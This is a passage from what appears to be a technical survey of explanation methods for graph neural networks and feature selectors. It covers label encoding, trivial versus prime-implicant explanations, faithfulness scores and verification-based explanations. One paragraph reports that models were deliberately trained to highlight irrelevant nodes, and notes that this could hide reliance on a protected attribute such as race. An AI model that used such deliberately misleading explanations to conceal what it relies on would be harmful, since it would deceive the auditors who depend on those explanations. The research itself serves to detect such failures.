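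The theorem doesn't apply to GNNExplainer, which adjusts all the mask values of a graph together. It also doesn't strictly cover the usual way of displaying PGExplainer's results, because taking the top-ranked edges compares scores across the whole graph. But the ranking still can't show that a second motif is redundant, because a high score for one motif doesn't lower the score of the other.

Huang and colleagues also blame information that the GNN loses when it combines messages from neighbours. To address both problems, K-FactExplainer splits the explanation function into factors, with a hyperparameter k, so that a single scoring rule doesn't have to fit every motif. They report consistently better explanations on synthetic and real data. But the split alone cannot overcome locality. If each factor is local and the explainer simply merges their selections, the result is local too, so the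 choice among factors has to depend on the whole graph.

MatchExplainer, the method of Wu and colleagues, does not train a selector. It pairs the graph with others that received the same prediction and greedily searches for the substructure each pair shares by comparing the frozen GNN's node vectors. For a molecule containing both -NO₂ and -NH₂, one pairing can therefore yield -NO₂ and another -NH₂. MatchExplainer keeps a candidate only if the GNN gives it the original label, then returns the one whose removal changes the prediction most. Both checks run the frozen GNN on graphs with parts missing, so the distribution shift can still affect which candidate is returned.

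## Selections that encode the label

Suppose every graph in a data set contains the same two edges, a and b, along with a motif whose type determines which of two equally common classes the graph belongs to. The motif is equally likely to be in any of four places, regardless of the class. A selector that returns the motif reveals 1 bit about the class and another 2 bits about the motif's place, so it scores 1 − 3β. Another selector could detect the motif and return edge a for class 1 and edge b for class 2. This also reveals the class but retains only 1 bit about the graph, so it scores 1 − β. That score is higher for every positive β, even though a and b are in every graph and their presence is unrelated to the class.

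This is label encoding, because the predictor can tell the label from which edge it receives, whatever that edge contains. It is possible only when the selector can choose different parts for different inputs, unlike in the earlier three-bit example, where Z was the same subset for every input. Counting parts instead of bits doesn't prevent it, since one edge is smaller than a motif.

### A theorem and a gap in its proof

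Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks they call statistically degraded. A task is statistically degraded if some function h maps each graph to one of the possible labels and, given h(G), the rest of the graph provides no more information about Y. Any task whose label is a function of the graph qualifies, with h(G) = Y. So does a task with two labels in which noise flips each graph's label with the same probability. In their example of a task that doesn't qualify, the input is two independent fair bits and Y equals one of them, chosen at random. If both bits are equally likely to be chosen, the probability that Y = 1 is 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the input, and a function with only two values can't distinguish three cases.

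Theorem 1 states that in a statistically degraded task, some selection attains the best possible IB score while depending on the graph only through h(G). The proof starts from any optimal selection G* and builds a replacement G′. To produce G′ for a graph G, compute h(G), forget everything else about the graph, and draw from the selections that G* makes across all graphs with the same value of h. Then

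I(G;G′) = I(h(G);G′) = I(h(G);G*) ≤ I(G;G*).

The first equality holds because G′ depends on the graph only through h(G), the second holds because G′ and G* are related to h(G) in the same way, and the last step follows from the data processing inequality. The prediction term stays the same because Y also depends on the graph only through h(G), so G′ scores at least as well as G*.

But the proof never requires G′ to be part of the input graph. If we apply it to the selector that returns the motif, a class 1 graph with its motif in the third place gets a class 1 motif in a random place. The score rises to 1 − β, but in three draws out of four the explanation points to a motif that isn't there. Huang and colleagues define an explanation as a subgraph of the input, so the theorem does not establish what they need.

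With that requirement added, the theorem is false in general. One counterexample has four equally common graphs, two in each class, with no edges in common. A selection that depends only on the class must be a subgraph of both graphs in that class, so it is always empty and scores 0. A selector that returns one edge from each class 1 graph and nothing for class 2 retains 1.5 bits and scores 1 − 1.5β, which is positive for β below 2/3.

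The conclusion holds for real subgraphs if the label is a function of the graph and the graphs of each class share some part that can serve as a code for that class. With two classes, one shared part is enough, because the selector can return nothing for the other class. Selecting the true motif is itself an optimal code if the motif always appears in the same form and place, but if it varies, a code built from shared parts scores higher. Such parts are easy to find in practice. For example, most reviews contain a full stop and a comma, and every image of a given size has a pixel in the top left corner.

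### When the label is a function of the input

The code scores (1 − β)H(Y), which Kolchinsky and colleagues showed is the maximum when Y is a function of X. It is the trivial solution Z = Y, encoded as parts of the input. Noisy data does not avoid the problem when Y is the label chosen by an ordinary trained model, because the model always gives the same input the same label.

Trivial solutions remain nearly optimal when Y is slightly random given X. If Y is a small distance ε from being a function of X, they come within order −ε log ε of the best score. For ε = 0.01, −ε log ε is about 0.07 bits.

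Choosing a different trade-off between prediction and compression doesn't remove the trivial solutions. For any amount of information up to H(Y), a summary that equals Y with some probability and is otherwise blank predicts as well as any other summary with the same amount of information. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest replacing I(X;Z) with its square, so that different values of β give different amounts of compression. This worked on MNIST, but the resulting summaries were not meaningful. One run put 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits in a third, and other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that finding useful summaries requires some criterion besides the IB.

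These results show that selections that encode the label are among the best solutions, but not that training finds them. The selector and predictor have to learn the code together, and gradient descent might first reach a selection that doesn't encode the label.

### One pixel per digit

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select a single pixel from each MNIST image. Its predictor identified the correct digit 96.0% of the time. If the pixel's position were fixed, its value could only be black or white, so the predictor could give at most two answers and would be right for about a fifth of the images. The selector must have classified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

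They also prove that this is optimal for any jointly trained selector and predictor with a penalty that grows with each selected feature. If the label is a function of the input and there are no more classes than features, the best selector keeps at most one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so selecting one pixel or none gives 785 possible signals for ten digits. Selecting two pixels adds over 300,000 more, enough to also encode how uncertain the prediction should be.

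To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on randomly masked inputs, where a fair coin flip determines whether each feature is shown. Because the masks are independent of the input, their positions contain no information about the label, so the predictor has to learn from the visible values. Retraining a predictor on the selector's output would not work as a test, since the new predictor could learn the code.

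REAL-X uses the same idea in training. It trains its predictor only on random masks, and it trains its selector to pick features from which that predictor can recover the label, with a fixed penalty per feature. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimization method but trains its predictor on the selector's masks. INVASE is another jointly trained method. In the table, "own predictor" is the accuracy of the network that comes with each method.

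| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A network given the whole image scored 97.8%. BASE-X and REAL-X differ only in how the predictor is trained, so the gap between them is the most informative comparison. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none. INVASE seems to have had a different problem, since it selected much the same pixels for every digit.

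Jethani and colleagues tuned each method to select as few pixels as possible while staying within 5% of the full network's accuracy. This rule favors selections that encode the label, because no other selections are more compact.

EVAL-X's random masks show about 392 of an image's 784 pixels, give or take 14, so it almost never trains on an image with one visible pixel. Although in principle it learns the right answer for every mask, in practice its answers for very small selections are extrapolations. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X's accuracy on synthetic data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X's AUC was within 0.03 of the separate models' AUC, and REAL-X still came first. This check is impossible with 784 pixels. The comparison also somewhat favours REAL-X, because its selector trains against the same kind of predictor that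 does the scoring.

In the synthetic data, a selection can also encode a feature that it omits. The sign of one feature, x₁₁, determines which of the other features affect the label. A selector can use x₁₁ to choose the relevant group and then leave x₁₁ out, because the predictor can infer its sign from the group it receives. L2X selected x₁₁ in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the data set, whereas REAL-X always selected it. Jethani and colleagues give a medical parallel, in which a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. An explanation that shows only the X-ray then contains real evidence but omits the blood test result that made the X-ray relevant. REAL-X's selections were more complete but included more irrelevant features, up to 10.7% of those it selected, compared with at most 1.6% for BASE-X.

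On chest X-rays labelled normal or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 out of 4, and L2X's was 3.57. These rankings measure usefulness to a doctor, but here they agree with the EVAL-X results.

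### Punctuation in reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls the same failure in text "degeneration". Its simplest example is a selector that returns the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The paper also proposes a selector that makes such codes easier to learn. A classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives this prediction as an extra input.

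The paper discourages codes by adding a complement predictor, which predicts the label from the words the selector drops. The selector incurs a penalty unless the selected words predict the label better than the dropped words by a set margin. In the table, the selector picks 10% of each beer review, and "precision" is the share of the selected words that people had also marked. The last two columns come from a harder data set containing only sentences about the beer's appearance.

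| Selector | Accuracy | Precision | Accuracy, appearance only | Accuracy from dropped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| with complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| receives predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

When the selector receives the predicted label, accuracy rises almost to the full-text level, but precision falls by 18 points. The words it leaves out predict the label nearly as well as the full text, so most of the evidence remains in them. For one review that compares a beer to swamp water, this selector returned ". looks", "no" and "no". With the complement predictor, it returned "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

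High accuracy from the dropped words doesn't prove that a selector uses a code. If a reviewer makes the same complaint twice, a selector that uses no code can pick one copy and drop the other. Here, the selector's low precision and high accuracy, combined with the high accuracy from the dropped words, suggest a code. Liu, Niu and colleagues found a similar case, in which the whole rationale for a positive review was a full stop.

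The complement predictor works against codes partly because it can also use them to predict the label. If the selector picks edge a for class 1 and edge b for class 2, the edge missing from the complement reveals the label as clearly as the selected edge does. But using this predictor also changes the goal and gives up some minimality. In the example where X₂ is a copy of X₁, the selector has to return both bits to leave nothing useful behind, while one is enough for the IB objective.

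### Graph models that select irrelevant nodes

Azzolin and colleagues prove a result for self-explaining GNNs that avoids the gap in Theorem 1, because their codes consist of nodes that are in the graph. They assume that every graph contains the same anchor set, with one node for each class. A selector that returns the correct class's node and a predictor that maps each anchor node to its class then together attain the lowest possible loss for GSAT, GMT-lin and SMGNN, among others.

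The result also applies to the losses used in practice, not just the exact IB. For GSAT, a code gives one node a keep-probability of 1 and leaves the rest at the prior rate r, so its penalty is −ln r, or 0.36 nats at r = 0.7. The penalty for keeping a six-node motif with certainty is 2.14 nats at the same r. The proof assumes that every keep-probability is either r or 1 and that at least one is 1.

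A second theorem drops the requirement that the same parts appear in every graph. It requires only a separate collection of subgraphs for each class, with every graph of a class containing at least one subgraph from that class's collection. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, selecting them gives a loss at least as low as selecting the true explanation. The assignment of parts to classes is arbitrary, so two equally accurate models can return the same node for opposite predictions.

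Their test data set, RBGV, makes such codes easy to recognise. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one isolated green node and one isolated violet node, neither of which affects the label. An accurate model has to use the red and blue nodes, so an explanation that consists only of the green or violet node is wrong.

Azzolin and colleagues first deliberately trained models to produce false explanations by adding a loss term that rewards the selector for returning designated irrelevant nodes. GSAT learned to highlight background pixels in images of digits and punctuation in sentences, while its accuracy fell by only 0.9 and 1.4 points, respectively. On the digits, the added term raised DIR's accuracy from 42% to 95% and SMGNN's from 90% to 95%, so at least in those cases, encoding the label in irrelevant nodes was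 easier to learn than selecting the relevant ones. Someone who controls the training could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race.

Codes also appeared without any such instruction. The table shows the results for other normally trained models on the test applied earlier to GSAT. This test rejects an explanation if restoring part of the discarded graph changes the prediction.

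| Data | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | Typical selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | green and violet nodes |
| digit images | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background pixels |
| sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation and common words |
| sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |

SMGNN used background pixels on one data set and emotional words on another, so the same loss can lead to either kind of solution. These results show that codes can arise in ordinary training, but not how often they do in typical use. Azzolin and colleagues built the green and violet nodes into RBGV and added an isolated comma and full stop to every sentence. Their GNN also includes a sum over all nodes in every update. With ordinary message passing, an isolated green node would receive no information about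 the red and blue nodes, so the selector could not use the green node as a signal.

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) proved earlier that, under idealized assumptions about the predictor, these models optimize for small subgraphs that preserve the prediction, and such subgraphs can be misleading even when they do not encode the label.

### Scoring by the original model

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to let the original model f judge the selection. Their modified objective minimises

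I(G;G_S) + α CE(Y, f(G_S)),

where CE is the cross-entropy between the label and the model's prediction from the selected subgraph. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already used this cross-entropy, but as a convenient approximation. Huang and colleagues argue that it is better than the exact term because it depends on what f itself predicts from the selection, not on how well some other predictor could recover the label. Since f is already trained and stays fixed, it can't learn a code along with the selector.

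In the opening example, every graph used to train f contained both a and b. If f gives each class a probability of one half given either edge alone, the code scores −β. The motif still scores 1 − 3β if f recognises it without the rest of the graph, so for β below 1/3 it beats both the code and the empty selection.

The protection is incomplete, because f must still output a prediction for an isolated edge, which is unlike its training data. If f happens to predict class 1 from a and class 2 from b, the choice of edge can encode the label again, and training rewards the selector for finding such cases. A selector can also choose the label first and then pick real evidence for it, since nearly every review in the experiments of Vo and colleagues contained ten sufficient words for each label.

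The compression term, I(G;G_S), also fails to penalize edges that appear in every graph, because their presence has no entropy. In a later summary of their work, Huang and colleagues replace this term with one based on the subgraph's expected size, which penalizes extra edges once the size exceeds a set limit. The resulting objective consists of a size penalty and a cross-entropy.

### Training on random masks

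REAL-X and EVAL-X don't need an original model, so they also work for self-explaining models. Azzolin and colleagues consider random masks impractical for graphs because removing nodes can change the true label. In RBGV, a graph with more blue nodes than red may have more red than blue after masking, so the predictor receives a label that contradicts the masked graph.

This objection overlooks that the predictor is supposed to learn the label of the whole graph given the visible nodes, so it should be uncertain when only a few are visible. If no small subset determines the label, a good method should show that, and REAL-X would have to select many nodes or predict poorly. Motifs are the practical difficulty. If each edge is kept with probability 1/2, a six-edge motif stays whole in only one mask out of 64 on average, so the predictor rarely trains on the complete motif. A higher keep-probability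 would help, but then the predictor would rarely train on a motif without its surroundings.

Testing with random masks also misses a selector that uses real evidence to signal the label it has chosen. Given a review with both praise and complaints, the selector can decide that the label is negative and return only the complaints. EVAL-X will predict "negative" from them, as it should, but the selection hides how close the decision was. According to Azzolin and colleagues, Hsia and co-authors showed in 2024 that selectors can exploit this kind of test, and Puli and co-authors responded by also estimating the mutual information between the mask and the label. This estimate needs careful interpretation because a legitimate mask can also reveal the label. In BA-2Motifs, for example, a house has six edges and a five-node cycle has five, so the number of selected edges is enough to distinguish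 the classes.

### Limiting the selector

Another approach is to restrict the selector's input, because a selector can only encode information it receives. PGExplainer's locality has this effect. If edge a is more steps from the motif than the GNN has layers, its score can't depend on the class, so the code in the opening example is impossible. But the same locality prevents PGExplainer from selecting one motif when several are present. It also gives little protection in a small molecule, where three steps reach much of the graph.

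Adding noise to the mask makes codes less reliable but does not rule them out. Suppose GSAT keeps node a with certainty and node b with probability 0.7. With hard 0-or-1 masks, the predictor would receive both nodes in 70% of draws and have to guess, for an average cross-entropy of 0.49 nats. With GSAT's soft masks, the predictor can usually tell the nodes apart, because the value for a is always 1 while the value for b is below 0.9 in 79% of draws at a temperature of 1. Even with hard masks, the selector could make the code reliable by always dropping b. The total penalty would be 1.56 nats, less than the penalty for keeping a five-node motif with certainty.

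Sharing one encoder between the selector and the predictor is not enough to prevent codes, though some researchers have argued that it is. GSAT shares its GNN this way and classified every RBGV graph correctly, but 59.3% of its explanations on that dataset failed the test of Azzolin and colleagues. A fixed limit on the selection's size doesn't prevent codes either. DIR keeps a set share of each graph, and when Azzolin and colleagues reduced that share on RBGV from 50% to 1%, its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. A selection that small could hold a single green or violet node, but not the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

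## What the smallest sufficient subgraph leaves out

An explanation can contain real evidence, with no code in it, and still reveal very little about how a model decides. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which they show to favour what they call a trivial explanation. For a classifier g and a graph G, this is a subgraph R of G with

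g(R) = g(G),

such that no smaller subgraph of G has the same label. Size can mean the number of nodes, edges or features. One prediction may have several trivial explanations, all equally small.

### Why the loss favours it

The theorem covers GSAT, GMT and models with a plain size penalty. It assumes that the predictor gives every graph, including fragments, its true label; that the selection never causes an error; and that the selector is hard, which for GSAT means every keep-probability is either 1 or the prior rate r.

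Under these assumptions the cross-entropy is already as low as it can go. Edges at r add nothing to GSAT's penalty, and each selected edge adds ln(1/r), so what remains of the loss is

β × (number of selected edges) × ln(1/r).

The selector can lower the compression term only by selecting fewer edges, and it has to stop when no smaller subgraph keeps the label. A size penalty leads to the same result, though the penalty per edge is different.

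The assumption that the predictor gives the true label of every fragment rules out label encoding, because such a predictor cannot learn to treat a full stop as a signal for "positive". It also rules out any harm from distribution shift.

The proof is weaker where it treats edges at r as absent from the predictor's input, because GSAT's predictor still receives them most of the time. Suppose the task is to tell whether a graph has any edges, and all three edges of a triangle are at r = 0.7. A random draw then keeps at least one edge 97.3% of the time, so the predictor can nearly always answer correctly without any selected edges. The trained selector may therefore fail to select even a trivial explanation.

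Real selectors also separate important edges from unimportant ones less clearly than the theorem requires. On one data set where the label depends on node colours, Azzolin and colleagues found that most of GSAT's edge scores were near r, with no group of edges clearly above the rest. An ideal selector run again on its own explanation would return all of it, since nothing smaller has the label. But when Tai and colleagues did such re-runs, the scores of unimportant edges often changed. The theorem is best read as describing the goal of training rather than its usual result.

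### One explanation for two classifiers

One classifier might label a graph positive when it has at least one edge, and another when it has no isolated nodes. They disagree on any graph that has both an edge and an isolated node. But a single edge with its two endpoints satisfies both rules, and no smaller non-empty graph satisfies either. Any single edge is therefore a trivial explanation for every positive prediction of either classifier.

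Negative predictions have the same problem. Suppose a graph has three nodes, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and one edge, between u₁ and u₂. The second rule labels this graph negative because u₃ is isolated, so a user would expect the explanation to be u₃. But u₁ by itself is also a graph with an isolated node, so it is just as good a trivial explanation as u₃, even though it has a neighbour in the full graph.

Collecting explanations from many graphs does not help tell the two classifiers apart, because both have single edges as explanations for positive graphs and single nodes for negative ones. Azzolin and colleagues propose a modest standard, that explanations should give some information about the classifier beyond the label it predicted, but these explanations give none.

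### Sufficient whatever is added back

A prime implicant explanation, a notion from logic, is stricter. It is a subgraph R such that every graph between R and G has the same label as G, and no smaller part of R has this property. The label must therefore stay the same whichever parts of G are added back to R, whereas a trivial explanation only has to keep the label when everything else is removed.

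On a triangle, the difference separates the two rules:

| Explanation | "Some edge exists" | "No node is isolated" |
|---|---|---|
| trivial | any one edge | any one edge |
| prime implicant | any one edge | any two edges |

One edge is not enough for the second rule, because adding back the third node without its edges leaves it isolated and flips the label. Two edges are enough because they touch all three nodes, so no addition can leave one isolated. The 2026 test by Azzolin and colleagues, which rejected most of GSAT's explanations on MUTAG, checks the same condition, that no addition flips the label, on a sample of the possible additions.

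The two notions coincide when the label depends on whether a motif is present. If R is the smallest subgraph that contains the motif, adding more of the molecule cannot remove the motif, so the label stays the same. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for positive predictions of any rule of the form "there are nodes such that …".

That is slightly too broad, since such a rule can also require an edge to be missing. For example, the chain a–b–c satisfies the rule "some two nodes are not joined" because a and c are not joined. Nodes a and b without their edge also satisfy it, but restoring the edge joins them and flips the label. The result holds for motifs whose presence is the evidence, which is the relevant case for most chemistry.

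Even there, a prime implicant need not be trivial, although a trivial explanation is always a prime implicant. Suppose a single chlorine atom is enough to make a molecule insoluble, and so is the large group -C₁₀H₉. In a molecule with both, each is a prime implicant explanation, but only the chlorine is trivial, because it is smaller. A user who sees only trivial explanations would never learn about the large group from such molecules. When a molecule has neither, none of its subgraphs does either, so a single atom is enough under both definitions and explains nothing.

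### Redundant evidence and zero faithfulness

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) holds that a good explanation should be both sufficient and necessary, and takes a probability for each from causal inference. Azzolin and colleagues use two related scores. Let s be the share of random deletions outside R that change the label, and n the share of random deletions inside R that do. Then

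Suf(R) = e^(−s) and Nec(R) = 1 − e^(−n),

and the faithfulness of R is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if either is zero. (They state that necessity reaches 1 when every deletion changes the label. By this formula it stops at 0.63, and sufficiency never falls below 0.37.)

A trivial explanation can have zero necessity. If the label depends only on whether a graph has any edges, and the graph has at least two, then a trivial explanation is one edge. Deleting it leaves another, so the label never changes. The same applies wherever evidence is redundant. If a molecule has two -NO₂ groups and the model needs only one, an explanation that shows one group has zero necessity, because the other group supports the same prediction.

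The scores for the triangle show how the result under each rule changes as the selection grows. They are calculated assuming that every non-empty set of edges is equally likely to be removed and that all the nodes stay.

| Edges selected | Suf, Nec and faithfulness for "some edge exists" | The same for "no node is isolated" |
|---|---|---|
| one | 1, 0, 0 | 0.72, 0, 0 |
| two | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.28, 0.44 |
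| three | 1, 0.13, 0.23 | 1, 0.44, 0.61 |

Azzolin and colleagues prove that R has maximum sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant explanation, and necessity above zero exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation of the graph. So for the molecule with two -NO₂ groups, R has to include part of both for its necessity to be above zero.

The table also gives a reason to be cautious about the combined score. For "no node is isolated", the whole triangle scores higher than two edges, even though two edges are enough whatever other edges are added back. Because the score increases with completeness, a selector trained to maximise it would tend to select the entire graph.

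### A second channel for rules that no subgraph can show

Some rules are hard to express as a subgraph of any size. If a graph is positive because it has more red nodes than blue, no small set of edges can show this. Azzolin and colleagues propose dual-channel GNNs to handle such rules. One channel is an ordinary self-explaining GNN such as GSAT, and the other adds up the feature vectors of all nodes and applies a linear model with few non-zero weights, which a person can read as a rule. A small network combines the two outputs and learns how much weight to give each channel. During training, the inputs to this network move gradually towards 0 or 1 so that their exact confidence values cannot carry hidden information.

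They tested the design on three synthetic tasks. The table gives percent accuracy for GSAT, its dual-channel version, and that version with one channel set to zero.

| Label depends on | GSAT | Dual-channel | Channel used | Without GSAT channel | Without linear channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more common colour | 99 | 100 | linear | 100 | 50 |
| a cycle and at least two red nodes | 99 | 100 | both | 50 | 60 |
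| which of three motifs is present | 93 | 93 | GSAT | 34 | 93 |

The model uses the appropriate channel each time, and the rules it learns are correct. For the task with a cycle, the linear channel in the SMGNN-based version learned an average threshold of 1.23 red nodes, which means "at least two".

Adding the second channel barely changes accuracy on familiar graphs, so the better argument for it comes from unfamiliar ones. On the cycle task with graphs of up to 250 nodes, it raised SMGNN's accuracy from 55% to 93%. On one shifted version of the motif task, however, it lowered SMGNN's accuracy from 62% to 43% and GSAT's from 57% to 49%. Azzolin and colleagues attribute these drops to the general instability of such tests. They may be right, but the design still has no reliable advantage when the label really does depend on a motif.

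On five real data sets, the dual-channel models scored within a point or two of the originals. A further test used AIDS, a set of compounds labelled by activity against HIV, with an added feature that let the linear channel count nodes and strong pressure towards simple models. The dual-channel version of GSAT reached an F1 of 99, leaving out two of its ten runs that did not use the linear channel, compared with 70 for GSAT alone. Its rule was that the molecule has at most about 13 atoms. A trivial explanation would be any single atom for a small molecule and any 14 atoms for a large one, so a chemist looking at subgraphs would be unlikely to notice that the model only counts atoms.

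To measure faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues divided the score of a randomly shuffled explanation by that of the real one. A ratio near 0 is good, and a ratio of 1 means the real explanation is no better than a shuffled one. On the cycle task, adding the second channel lowered the ratio from 0.65 to 0.04 for SMGNN, but only from 0.42 to 0.39 for GSAT, with a very large spread. On the motif task, SMGNN scored exactly 1.00 with and without the second channel, which is surprising because small explanations should work best on motif tasks. Either the predictor ignored the edge scores, or the test deleted too little of the graph (at most a tenth at a time) to reveal a difference.

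The second channel also leaves the opening example unsolved. Summing node features cannot show whether any node is isolated unless the features already record whether each node has neighbours. And if a graph contains two cycles, the GNN channel still need not show both.

### Listing every sufficient subset

A simpler way to handle redundant evidence is to keep looking for explanations after finding the first. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) do this in *What made you do this?* for any model decision where the output exceeds a threshold. Their method starts with the full input and repeatedly masks the feature whose loss lowers the output least. It then adds features back in reverse order until the output passes the threshold again. The restored features form a sufficient input subset (SIS). The method permanently masks that subset and searches the rest of the input for another, stopping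 when the remaining features no longer support the decision.

For "some edge exists", this procedure would return each edge of the triangle as a separate explanation. Each one is as small as a trivial explanation, but together they show that any edge is sufficient. Masking the whole collection always changes the decision, so the collection is necessary even though no single member is. In one positive beer review from the paper, the procedure finds three separate subsets of words, each enough for the network to predict a good aroma.

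The subsets also meet a modest standard that trivial explanations fail, because they depend on the model being explained. Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of network on beer reviews and two on MNIST digits, with similar accuracy within each pair. The subsets found for one network were typically insufficient for the other. On MNIST, a convolutional network relied on short continuous strokes, while a simpler network used pixels spread over the whole digit.

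Finding the first subset in a 231-word review takes about 27,000 runs of the model, although many of them can run in parallel. The search is greedy, so it guarantees only that no single feature can be removed from a subset without making it insufficient. A smaller sufficient subset may exist.

SIS also tests sufficiency with only one replacement for each masked feature, its average value. In this respect its subsets are more like trivial explanations than prime implicants. Carter and colleagues found that replacing features with values sampled from the data changed the predictions about as much as using the average did, but other replacement values might still reverse the decision.

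### The cost of a proof

Formal verification can prove that no values of the omitted inputs change a neural network's prediction, at least within a limited range. A verifier is a program that either proves a property for all inputs in some range or finds a counterexample. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a set of pixels sufficient if the prediction stays the same when those pixels are fixed and all others vary within a small distance of their original values. The basic method starts with every pixel fixed and tries to release them one at a time, keeping a pixel only if the proof fails without it. To save time, they first merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any proof for it also holds for the original. They use a larger network only when the smaller one is too coarse to decide.

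The table shows the share of explanations that passed the check and the average time per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, and GTSRB contains images of traffic signs. Anchors is an older method that tests subsets on random samples.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Verification, full network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
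| Verification, merged network first | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Most subsets from the sampling methods are therefore not guaranteed to be sufficient, despite their name. A proof for one traffic sign takes nearly three hours even with the faster method, although verification was faster than SIS on MNIST.

The proven explanations are not small either. With a 100-second limit, the merged-network method kept an average of 204 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and the basic method kept 409.

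*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by releasing many pixels at once. Testing each pixel alone is not enough, because releasing either of two pixels may leave the prediction unchanged while releasing both changes it, as with the copied bit. FAME therefore computes an upper limit on the combined effect of a group. On one traffic-sign network, it found explanations of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+, an earlier method with an exact verifier. Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but on another of the four networks they were larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+.

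These proofs let the unselected pixels vary only slightly, by up to 0.05 on MNIST in the FAME experiments, so most of the picture stays visible. If a network's prediction stays the same under such small changes to all the pixels, even the empty set is a sufficient explanation. A certified subset therefore shows which pixels keep the prediction stable when the others change slightly, but not which pixels would produce it if the others were removed.

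### Networks trained to give short reasons

Searching for the smallest sufficient subset after training is slow, and it is also hard in principle. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for a network with standard ReLU units, the problem is NP-complete even in its easiest version, where a fixed baseline fills the rest of the input. It is harder still if the prediction must stay the same for every filling in a range, and even roughly approximating the smallest size is intractable in general.

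Sufficient subset training (SST) trains a network to output its own explanation. The network first processes the whole input and outputs a label and a mask that selects features. It then processes the input again with the unselected features altered. The alteration can set them to a fixed baseline or random values, or apply the most damaging small changes that an attack can find. The loss combines the usual error on the label, a penalty if the second prediction differs from the first, and a penalty on the size of the mask.

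With the attack version, they compared SST with SIS run on ordinary networks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. "Survives attack" is the share of explanations for which the attack failed to change the prediction.

| Data set | Size, SIS | Size, SST | Survives attack, SIS | Survives attack, SST | SST's accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 1.4% | 98.1% | 99.3% | +0.2 |
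| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 13.0% | 84.6% | 90.4% | −2.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 0.46% | 77.3% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

SST produces an explanation in a fraction of a millisecond, compared with over four minutes for SIS on ImageNet, but training it takes at least twice as much computation as usual. The 98.1% for SIS on MNIST is much higher than the 22% in the verification experiment. The networks and settings differ, and a failed attack is also much weaker evidence than a proof.

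The explanation depends heavily on how the omitted input is altered. On IMDB reviews, SST kept 29% of the text when a mask symbol replaced the rest, and 50% when random words did. The order was reversed on MNIST, where SST kept 24% of the image when zeros replaced the rest, but only 0.65%, about five pixels, when random values did.

Under random filling, 99.1% of these five-pixel selections preserved the prediction. With so few pixels, the choice of pixels may itself encode the prediction, as with L2X's single pixel, because SST also trains its predictor on masks that the network itself chooses.

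### The case for small explanations

Azzolin and colleagues do not conclude that self-explaining GNNs should aim for prime implicants or for maximum faithfulness. Both can require large explanations, and an explanation as complicated as the model helps a user little. For the rule "no node is isolated", a prime implicant has to touch every node, so in a graph of 100 nodes it needs at least 50 edges. For the rule "some edge exists", the most faithful explanation is the whole graph. Checking such explanations is also impractical, because there are about a million ways to restore some of 20 discarded edges.

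When a motif determines the label, they argue, the smallest subgraph is the right target because it is easy to read and stays sufficient whatever else the graph contains. Many practical tasks have this form, such as looking for chemical groups that are known warning signs of toxicity.

This defence is sound for a user who wants one adequate reason for a prediction. It is weaker for an auditor, who may need to know whether removing that reason would change the prediction. For motif tasks, it is easy to meet both needs by continuing the search, as SIS does. A molecule with two -NO₂ groups then gets two short explanations, and the chemist can see that altering only one group would not change the prediction.

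## BA-2Motifs and MUTAG: checking subgraphs against known motifs

Most of the recovery scores for GSAT, PGExplainer and their successors come from data sets that include the correct subgraph for each graph, so researchers can check explanations against it on a large scale. BA-2Motifs and MUTAG are the two most used in papers on graph classification.

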